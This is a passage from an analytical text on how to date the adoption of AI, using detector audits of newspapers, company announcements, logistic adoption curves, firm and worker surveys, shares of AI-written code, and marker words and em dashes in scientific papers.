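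Two other estimates of Pangram's false-positive rate are higher but still low. A study by Jabarian and Imas, which the audit cites, found a rate of 0.08%. The auditors also tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write them. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 recent articles. It flagged 17,059, so false positives could explain only about 1% of those flags.

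Detection errors matter more where AI use is rare. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could account for about one in seven of the flagged news articles in the three national papers. Russell and colleagues also report that AI use in opinion articles rose about 25-fold, from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, but the 2022 figure is no higher than the error rate. True use that year might have been almost zero, so the multiple could be nearly anything. The rise of about three percentage points is much more reliable.

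The researchers also gave GPTZero, a competing detector, 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI-generated. Pangram had labelled about ten times as many articles human as it had flagged, so if the same rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would drop about 3,700 of Pangram's flags and add about 3,400 of its own, leaving the total of 9.1% nearly unchanged. This calculation is rough because the test left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, but it suggests that the share for the whole industry is more reliable than the label on any particular article.

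The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites but had to exclude about three-quarters of them because they were unreachable or had no working news feed. The sample also leaves out print-only newspapers. The most important limit for dating is that the sample covers only three months of articles, so it cannot show when the use of AI began.

To study timing, the researchers collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had published before ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of their earlier work, then 15.7% of their articles in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. The researchers had selected these reporters because each had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025, so some rise was certain, and the figures are weak evidence about reporters in general. But they do show that most of the rise among these heavy users came by the end of 2024, months before the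 audit revealed it. Russell and colleagues have promised to keep updating a public dashboard with new articles and checks for disclosure, which could eventually track AI use over time across the whole industry.

### Why publishers keep quiet

Publishers have good commercial reasons not to label AI-assisted work. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. They also cite experiments in which readers found the same kind of news less credible once they learned a machine had produced it. Readers rarely recognise AI writing without help, so a publisher that stays silent will probably avoid this loss of confidence. If an outsider exposes the AI use, however, readers may resent the silence as well.

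A legal duty to disclose AI use could also make it more visible, but the European Union's covers only some uses. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that make generative AI must mark its output in a form software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic but false image, recording or video, must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

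The rule for text exempts a publisher from disclosure if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could meet this condition. If the Act had covered the American newspapers in the audit, it would probably have required labels on few of the flagged articles, apart from those of a publication with no real editors. Russell and colleagues found one apparent example, *Argonaut*, a newspaper whose reporters seemed to be AI personas. Even where disclosure is compulsory, a label shows only that AI helped with that article, and the Act does not require a publisher to say when it began using AI.

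### Announcements without a change in the work

Some firms do the opposite and announce AI that they do not use. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the investment adviser Delphia of falsely claiming, between 2019 and 2023, that it used its clients' data in an AI system for choosing investments. According to the regulator, Delphia had never built this capability. The firm settled without admitting or denying the accusation. If the accusation was correct, an analyst who trusted Delphia's marketing would have recorded an adoption of AI in 2019 that never happened.

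Layoffs are harder to judge because they can have several causes at once. A company that overhired during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. American employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But when New York began asking employers in March 2025 whether automation had contributed to a mass layoff, none said it had in the first months. Employers may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, but they may also understate it on an official form to avoid political attention.

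When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, it told staff in a memo how much AI was transforming business, and many people blamed AI for the cuts. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and gave the company's culture as the reason. To use such an announcement to date a change caused by AI, an analyst would need evidence that the work itself had changed, for example that software now did tasks the dismissed employees used to do. If their former colleagues had absorbed the work, or the company had dropped it, the announcement would only show when the company cut costs.

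### Announcements as limits on a date

Announcements are most useful for setting the earliest and latest dates when a change could have happened. Google's statement of 27 September 2016 covered only translation from Chinese to English, and its statement of 15 November included Japanese. If both were accurate, the switch for Japanese must have happened between those dates. Users' reports narrow this to around 11 November. The range is narrow because Google controlled the product and could know exactly when it had changed.

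An announcement by a firm that merely uses AI usually establishes only the latest date by which that use began. If a newspaper credibly discloses in June 2025 that AI helped to write an article, it began using AI no later than that month, but the disclosure doesn't establish an earliest date. A rival's silence in June establishes neither date. An official policy is weaker evidence than a disclosure, because a firm may adopt one before anyone there uses AI or long after. A newspaper that published its first AI policy in 2025 might have employed one of the ten reporters in the audit, who already used AI routinely while their editors were still deciding what to allow.

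## Dating by share of use

Analysts usually date an industry-wide transition by how widely the technology is used rather than by firms' announcements. They estimate the adoption share, which is the fraction of firms, workers, hours or products that use the technology, and find when it passed a chosen level. The choice of level and the choice of what to count can each move the date by years.

### The logistic curve

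Adoption shares tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which makes an S shape on a graph. The economist Zvi Griliches gave this pattern its standard treatment in 1957, in a study of hybrid corn. Hybrid seed yielded more than ordinary seed, though farmers had to buy it afresh each year. Griliches took the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each American state and fitted a logistic curve to it. In its simplest form, the curve is

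s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the adoption share at time t, t0 is the date when it reaches half, and k sets how steeply it climbs. The share grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade.

Griliches also let the ceiling be lower than 100%, since hybrid seed was not profitable everywhere. He dated the start in each area to the year hybrid seed reached 10% of its ceiling, because by then farmers could buy good hybrids in commercial quantities. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% in about four years. Farmers in the South started later and adopted hybrids more slowly, partly because seed companies took longer to breed varieties that suited the region.

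Suppose an industry's adoption share follows the curve with k = 0.8 a year and t0 = 2026. Rearranging the formula gives the date when the share reaches s as t = t0 + ln(s/(1 − s))/k. For a share of 10%, ln(0.1/0.9) is −2.20. Dividing by 0.8 gives −2.75, so the industry passes 10% about two years and nine months before the start of 2026.

| Adoption share | Date on the curve | Season |
|---|---|---|
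| 1% | 2020.3 | Spring 2020 |
| 10% | 2023.3 | Spring 2023 |
| 50% | 2026.0 | Start of 2026 |
| 90% | 2028.7 | Autumn 2028 |

Two analysts with the same perfect data could disagree by more than eight years about when the transition happened if one dates it to the first 1% of users and the other to 90%.

The simple formula also assumes that everyone will eventually adopt. Suppose an analyst in 2023 has only the first two figures in the table, 1% and 10%. A curve with a ceiling of 30% fits them equally well. On that curve, growth starts to slow in early 2024, the share is about 26% at the start of 2026, and it never reaches half. In early 2024 the two curves are at 17% and 15%, a gap too small for many surveys to detect reliably. Early figures are therefore a poor guide to whether or when a majority will adopt.

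Adoption can also be much faster than in this example. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Fewer than 10% had used AI for their studies before spring 2023, about 39% had by that autumn, and 82.5% had by the winter of 2024–25. The paper contrasts this rise with the S-shaped curves of earlier technologies, but a steep S-curve would look much the same. Even with adoption this fast, the dates for 10% and 80% are nearly two years apart.

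### One per cent in the median sector

A low threshold suits economists who want to study everything that followed a technology's arrival. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) start an era when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median sector, the one with as many sectors ahead of it as behind it. Using the median prevents a single early-adopting industry from setting the start date.

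"General Purpose Technologies" (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of the electricity era to 1894, when the median of 15 manufacturing industries got 1% of its horsepower from electric motors. For information technology, the paper applies the same threshold to the share of computers and software in the capital stock (everything durable that firms use in production, including buildings) of 62 sectors, which gives 1971. It ends an era when adoption levels off. Electricity reached that point around 1930, but computers had not when the paper was written.

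Both starting dates match well-known events. A hydroelectric plant started up at Niagara Falls in 1894, and Intel invented its first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jovanovic and Rousseau had already linked the dates to these events and present the rule as another way to arrive at them. They acknowledge that earlier events could also mark the start. Edison had a large power station running in New York by 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. They also leave open whether 1% is the right percentage.

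The date for electricity depends on a straight line drawn across a gap in the data, between figures for about 1890 and 1900. Adoption on a logistic curve instead starts with steady percentage growth, which curves upwards. If the median industry's share had been 0.1% in 1890 and 2.35% in 1900, for example, a straight line would cross 1% in 1894, while steady percentage growth would cross it in 1897.

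A 1% share also probably doesn't mean the same thing for both technologies. Electric motors could in principle supply all of a factory's power, but computers can never make up all of a firm's capital, because the firm also needs space to house them. If the ceiling for computers were 10% of capital, a 1% share would already be a tenth of that ceiling. Griliches's rule dates the start of a technology's spread to when it reaches 10% of its ceiling. By that rule, the computer era would still start in 1971, but electrification would not start until motors supplied about 10% of the median industry's power, some years after 1894.

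The rule would be hard to apply to AI, because the main official survey began too late. When the Census Bureau started asking American firms about AI in September 2023, about 3% to 5% of firms in every size group already used it. Firms as a whole probably passed 1% before anyone was collecting regular figures.

### Firms, workers and working hours

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Each business in the panel answers every twelve weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, puts the share of American firms using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

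Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five. Weighting firms by number of employees therefore raises the overall share. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers.

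Surveys of workers give higher figures still. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a nationally representative sample of Americans whether they use generative AI for their job. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the share who do at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys of firms and workers for late 2025 and found that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI.

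Both figures can be right. Imagine ten firms, nine with two employees each and one with 82. If half the employees of the large firm use AI and nobody else does, then 10% of firms and 41% of workers use it. Some workers may also use AI without their employer knowing, so the firm answers "no".

The share of working hours spent using AI is much lower. The economists ask people who used AI in the past week how many days they used it and for how long each day. Both answers come in ranges, so someone who works eight hours a day and used AI every workday for one to four hours could have used it for 5 to 20 hours that week. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, use the midpoint, here 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week. Across all employed adults, the share of hours rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according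 to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of hours that workers think AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% over the same period.

| Unit | Latest share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Firms, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
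| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Working hours | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |

The date of majority use depends heavily on whether analysts count workers or working hours. If both shares stayed on the logistic curves that pass through their first and latest figures, half of workers would use AI by early 2027, but AI would assist half of working hours only around 2037. Neither date is a very reliable forecast, since each comes from two points and assumes a ceiling of 100%. The survey also counts only time that people spend actively using AI. If an employee gives an AI agent a task and goes to a meeting, the agent's work during the meeting is not counted, so the hours measure could miss a growing part of what AI does.

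Changes in narrower groups are harder to date because the estimates fluctuate. For workers in the life, physical and social sciences, the share of hours rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1% in the second. An analyst using a 10% threshold would date the change in scientific work to early 2026, but each sample includes so few scientists that the timing could easily be due to chance.

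The date also depends on how often people must use AI to be counted as users. Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But this included people who used it only a few times a year, and 28% used it daily or weekly. In Gallup's survey the previous autumn, 12% used it daily, according to Fortune (2026). At Middlebury, 82.5% of students used AI for their studies, but 59% did so at least a few times a month, 37% at least a few times a week and just under 11% daily or almost daily.

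Surveys can disagree even about whether AI use is rising or falling. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Gallup finds that use at work is still rising, as do Bick and colleagues, but Hartley and colleagues report a fall. A rise is more likely, because the Census figures for firms are also going up.

An analyst could adapt Jovanovic and Rousseau's approach by looking at the median occupation. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The median occupation has therefore passed 20% but has not reached 50%. The median for individual job tasks is still below 20%.

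### The false jump of November 2025

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to 17%.

If the two series are joined, AI use appears to almost double in about two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, though an analyst who didn't know about the change might look for a new product that caused it. A restaurant that used AI to write advertisements could reasonably have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one without changing what it did.

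European data support this explanation. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, the most common purposes. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists used this pattern to predict that 34% of American firms would be using AI in early 2025, twice the share the Census Bureau found when it changed its question. They suspect the remaining gap arises partly because Eurostat lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

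Firms seem to have adopted AI at much the same pace before and after the question changed. On a logistic curve, the rise from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 implies a growth rate, k, of about 0.5 a year, as does the rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 under the new question. The new wording therefore seems to have raised the reported share but not the pace of growth. The jump from 10% to 17.3% is equivalent to about fifteen months of growth at that rate.

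The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order on terminology, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". This time the share showed no obvious jump, going from 24.6% in the last survey with the old name to 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

Short dips can mislead as well. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the share under the broader question had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The Bureau stopped asking the old question soon after the apparent fall, so nobody can check what happened afterwards under that wording.

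Analysts can check the series against firms' own plans, because the Census Bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months. About 9% expected to at the start of 2025, and actual use had reached roughly that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it in late June. The survey therefore seems consistent from one period to the next, as long as its wording stays the same.

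Other surveys of firms produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. An analyst using this survey rather than the Census survey would conclude that most firms had adopted AI by early 2026. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Most of these firms had adopted AI but did not yet depend on it, much as factories at first used electric motors to drive their old line shafts.

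### AI's share of computer code

Programmers keep a dated record of each change to their code, so researchers can study the adoption of AI in software without surveying them. The obvious starting point is June 2021, when GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated how much code AI wrote in the years around this release. They analysed more than 30 million GitHub contributions by about 160,000 developers, all in Python, a widely used programming language.

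Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell functions written by AI from those written by people. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before AI could write useful code. For each one, they had a language model describe in English what the function did, then had a second model write a new function from that description. The two functions in each pair did nearly the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in how the code was written rather than in what it was for. In a 2025 draft, they report a test score of 0.964, which means that, given one AI function and one human function, the classifier would rank them correctly about 96% of the time.

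The researchers found that the share of AI-written functions from American developers rose from zero in 2020 to about 5% in 2022 and 29% in the last quarter of 2024. It jumped after the Copilot preview, after ChatGPT's release and again after GPT-4 and similar models came out in 2023. Since the estimate for 2020 is zero, human-written code mistaken for AI-written code probably explains little of the later rise. By the end of 2024, the share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

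The invented curve at the start of this section, with k = 0.8 and t0 = 2026, fits the American figures well, giving 6% for the middle of 2022 and 29% for late 2024. But it passes 1% in spring 2020, more than a year before programmers could try Copilot. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no starting date, and extending it backwards can put the first users before the invention. If American developers stayed on the curve after 2024, AI was writing half of their functions by the start of 2026, but the data end too early to confirm this.

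The estimates cover only public Python code on GitHub, and commercial programmers may work differently. The figure for China may be unrepresentative because many programmers there use another site, Gitee. Newer AI models may also write code in styles that the classifier was not trained to recognise.

Not all programming data show jumps after product releases. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on difficult problems, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs that users had asked AI for help, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. These signs were more common among users who joined in later years, but the timing of the increase did not closely match the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. The signs are indirect, so part of the increase could have other causes, such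 as better teaching materials.

### Company figures for AI-written code

The best-known figures for the period since 2024 come from companies that make AI. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. It put the share at half in autumn 2025 and at 75% in April 2026. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the shared version of a program) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

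Both companies sell AI tools to programmers, and outsiders cannot check their figures. The figures may also measure different things. Suppose an engineer asks AI for 100 lines of code, keeps 40 of them and writes another 60. AI wrote 40% of the finished lines but contributed to 100% of the changes. AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same job, which would raise its share of the lines without raising its share of the work.

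Google's figures do not fit a single logistic curve. On such a curve, going from 25% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 75%. At Google, the first step took about a year and the second about six months. Adoption may have sped up because AI agents became able to write whole programs, or Google may have changed how it counts, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

| Threshold | Date | Code counted |
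|---|---|---|
| First preview of Copilot | June 2021 | None |
| 1% | Between 2020 and 2022 | Public Python functions, United States |
| 5% | 2022 | Public Python functions, United States |
| 10% | By the end of 2024 | Public Python functions, China |
| 25% | By October 2024 | New code at Google (self-reported) |
| 50% | Autumn 2025 | New code at Google (self-reported) |
| 50% | Between February 2025 and May 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic (self-reported) |
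| 75% | April 2026 | New code at Google (self-reported) |
| 80% | By May 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic (self-reported) |

The dates for software run from 2021 to 2026. The dates for thresholds of 50% or more all come from leading AI companies, so they are probably earlier than the dates for the industry as a whole. A bank that maintains decades-old programs might reach the same shares years later.

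### Use and output in software

AI can write a large share of code while raising programmers' output only slightly. Daniotti and colleagues compared periods when the same developers used more AI with periods when they used less. They estimate that AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, when it was writing 29% of the functions in American developers' code. They measured output in commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project. Only experienced developers showed a gain, although less experienced developers used AI more.

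The estimate is uncertain. The 2025 draft put the gain at 2.4%, even though its figure for AI's share of code was almost the same, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for establishing causes. A developer who starts a big project might use more AI and make more commits for that reason alone. But in the researchers' placebo test on the years before AI coding tools, when anything the classifier flagged was a mistake, the false flags did not predict output. Field experiments have found larger gains, including one with about 13.6% more commits.

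More recent tools appear to have larger effects on coding activity, but much of the increase does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both increases applied to the same projects, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

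Several things could explain this. People still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, which limits the benefit of faster coding just as phone calls and signatures limited the insurance clerk. Programmers may also be putting more into each release, or writing code they later throw away. The flat downloads suggest that some of the extra releases are programs few people want, though users have limited time to try new software, however good it is.

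Workers might struggle without a technology even if it has little effect on output, so one way to test for dependence is to observe them when it is unavailable. Yao cites a study of a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it. He also cites a study of doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Both groups would count as users in a survey, but only the doctors seem to have come to depend on AI.

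## Dating by traces in published text

A survey can measure AI use only from the date it begins. Published writing is dated, so an analyst in 2026 can still search papers from 2023 for signs of AI. The newspaper audit did this with a detector that labelled individual articles. Another approach looks for words or punctuation marks that suddenly become more common across thousands of texts, without labelling each text.

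### From one word to a share of papers

Holzwarth and colleagues used this second approach for their estimates for biomedical publishing. They collected about 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 and tracked 379 marker words, which earlier research had picked out because their use rose markedly in 2024. The list includes "delves", which few scientists used before ChatGPT, and everyday words such as "these" and "potential".

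For each word, the researchers found q, the share of papers that contained it. They fitted a straight line to the values of q from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. The extended line estimates p, the share that would have contained the word if nobody had used a language model. For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and p was 0.33.

The simplest estimate is the gap between the two, 17 percentage points. This is too low, because AI may also have helped with abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Of every 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained the word without AI and 67 would not. By December 2025, 17 of those 67 had gained it, so AI had probably helped with at least 17 in 67, or 25%. If AI use was just as common among the other 33, at least 25% of all the abstracts had AI help.

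The same argument works as algebra. Let β be the share of papers written with AI help, and a the chance that such a paper contains the word. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βa, so β = (q − p)/(a − p)

Nobody can observe a directly, but it cannot be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible value of β:

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

For "these", this is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The true share, β, could be much higher. For example, if only 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contained "these", β would be 0.17/0.27, or 63%.

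### Sets of words

To tighten the bound, the researchers needed something that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains. No single word is common enough, so they counted papers with at least one word from a set. For one set of 251 words, the share was 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. From these figures and the earlier trend, they estimated that 68% of papers in 2025 had AI help. This implies that they expected about 16% of papers to contain none of the words if AI had not been used, but only 5% did. Roughly two-thirds of the papers expected to lack these words therefore contained at least one.

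Adding more words brings a closer to 1, but it also raises p. Once almost every human-written paper contains a word from the set, a tiny error in p greatly changes the result. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded any with a standard error above 2.5 points, and kept the highest remaining bound. The highest bounds usually came from sets that appeared in nearly all papers, so the researchers treat the result as an estimate of AI use, not just a minimum. In tests on simulated papers, the procedure came within two points of the true share.

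However, the simulation assigned AI help at random, and real authors do not use it at random. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. Estimated AI use in 2025 was 37% for the English-speaking countries and 72% for the others. The countries that use AI most therefore produce a disproportionate share of the papers that would have lacked marker words, and the method bases its estimate only on what happened to those papers. Averaging the two groups by their number of papers gives about 61%, compared with 68% when the method treats all countries together. This suggests that the combined estimate somewhat overstates AI use, though the check is rough because the numbers of papers cover all of 2017 to 2025.

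### The year when most papers had AI help

The year in which AI-assisted papers became the majority depends on the estimator as well as on the part of the paper counted.

| Text and method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First year above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues | 19% | 52% | 77% | 2024 |
| Biomedical abstracts, same method | 9% | 31% | 53% | 2025 |
| Random 255-word passages from the full papers, same method | 7% | 21% | 36% | None so far |
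| Full papers from four large publishers, Siler's method | 12% | 36% | 57% | 2025 |

In December 2025 alone, the figures for the first three rows were 89%, 68% and 40%. The figure for full papers is the highest because a long paper gives its authors more chances to use AI, and a single rewritten paragraph can be enough to count. The figure for short passages is closer to the share of scientific prose that AI has written or edited, and it was still below half.

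Even 2024 is an uncertain date for full papers. The estimate of 52% has a standard error of four points, so the true share could easily have been below half, especially if the method slightly overestimates. A majority in 2025 is much more certain, and it also fits a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

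Earlier studies put the share for 2024 at only 12 to 16%. They used the simple gap, q − p, which must be small when the words are already common. If 84% of papers would contain a word from the set anyway, the gap cannot exceed 16 points even if AI helps with every paper. Rare words allow a larger gap, but many AI-assisted papers don't contain them.

Some researchers still use this older method. In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer (2026) applied it to 149,452 abstracts from the American Society of Civil Engineers. They estimated that 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025 showed AI influence. Engineers may use AI less than biomedical researchers, but the choice of estimator could produce much of the difference. Even in biomedical abstracts, the gap for "these" was only 17 points in a month when Holzwarth and colleagues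 estimated AI use at 68%.

A third method avoids having to guess the value of a. Researchers ask a language model to write or edit sample texts, then measure how often the model's characteristic words appear in them. But the resulting estimate depends heavily on the model and the instructions. Two teams that used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 35% and 18%.

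### Em dashes in medical preprints

Punctuation can leave traces too. Many readers associate the em dash with AI, partly because most keyboards have no key for it. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, tested this impression on preprints from medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the section or test with the most striking result. The main measure was the share of preprints with at least one em dash in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their findings.

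| Year | Preprints | Share with an em dash in the Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,061 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 11,367 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 9,681 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 10,281 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 12,097 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 14,145 | 20.3% |

Among the 69,632 preprints, the share barely changed in the year after ChatGPT's release, then doubled in 2024 and rose by more in 2025. It was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, so the rise may have levelled off.

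Czuma examined the timing with an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it. The method separates a sudden jump at that date from a change in slope. Czuma fixed the date at ChatGPT's release and fitted the lines to quarterly log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of texts with an em dash to texts without one.

Before the release, the slope was 0.010 a quarter, too small to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was steeper by 0.199 (95% confidence interval 0.178 to 0.220), so the odds that a Discussion contained an em dash grew by about 23% a quarter.

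The share stayed flat for about a year after ChatGPT's release and then climbed. A straight line drawn through both periods has to start too low, which is why the model estimated a change in level of −0.80 at the release, even though the odds did not actually fall by more than half, as that figure implies. The line takes 0.80/0.199, or about four quarters, to get back to the old trend. So although Czuma placed the break in November 2022, the coefficients suggest that the rise began around the end of 2023.

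Czuma also ran two placebo tests. The first split the pre-ChatGPT preprints at an arbitrary date, 30 June 2021. The share with an em dash differed by only 0.13 points between the two groups (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.58), so em dashes were not already becoming much more common before ChatGPT.

The second test used parts of a preprint that authors have little reason to polish. The share of acknowledgments with an em dash rose from 0.22% to 0.46%, and the share of data availability statements with one rose from zero to 0.003%. If medRxiv's software had started turning other marks into em dashes, these sections should have changed as well. The result for acknowledgments is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the share roughly doubled, while the share in Discussions rose 2.7-fold. Czuma concedes that nearly all common punctuation became slightly more frequent, but such a general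 drift is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 20% in two years.

Em dashes lagged behind marker words, which began to rise in early 2023. This is odd because journal papers usually appear months after they are written, while preprints appear much sooner, so a change in writing should reach medRxiv first. Czuma suggests that cautious researchers were slow to adopt AI and did so later because the models had improved. Medical researchers may instead have already been using AI in 2023, but with models that added fewer em dashes than later ones. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and an analyst who used only em dashes could date the change a year too late.

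### Declared and detected use

Outside the registered plan, Czuma also searched the preprints for declarations that the authors had used generative AI to prepare the manuscript. The share with such a declaration was 0.5% in 2023, 1.2% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025. The search software missed about as many declarations as it wrongly flagged, so the totals are probably close to correct.

An analyst who trusted declarations alone would conclude that few medical researchers were writing with AI in 2025. The 20.3% of Discussions with an em dash is also a poor measure of AI use, since some people like em dashes and much AI-assisted writing has none. But together, the two figures allow a rough estimate. Among the preprints from 2025 that declared AI use, 32.1% had an em dash in the Discussion. If these preprints are typical of AI-assisted ones, then a is about 0.32. Without AI, p would be about 0.04,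 as it was before ChatGPT. The formula from the start of this section then gives

β = (0.203 − 0.04)/(0.32 − 0.04) = 0.58

By this calculation, AI helped with about 58% of preprints in 2025, sixteen times the share that declared it. Sampling error in the 32.1% alone gives a range of roughly 50 to 67%. The result could be further off if authors who declare AI use differ from those who don't. If they use it more heavily, for example, a is lower among the rest and the true share is higher. Even so, Holzwarth and colleagues used entirely different evidence and found a fairly close figure, 68%, for Discussion sections of published papers in the same year.

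### Korean abstracts

The same kind of research can give different dates for different languages. In the working paper *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) examined 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. In 2023, no style word rose more than one percentage point above its expected frequency, within the range of error Lee found for pre-ChatGPT years. The rise began in late 2024, continued through 2025 and flattened in mid-2026. By then, a formal verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. A plainer verb meaning "look into" had fallen to 1.3%, about a quarter of its expected level.

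Most of these articles also have an English abstract, where the change appeared in 2023, about a year earlier. The comparison is unusually clean because each article's two abstracts have the same authors, subject and publication date. Korean researchers may have first used AI for the language they found harder to write. Or they may have used it for both from the start, and early models may have left fewer traces in Korean.

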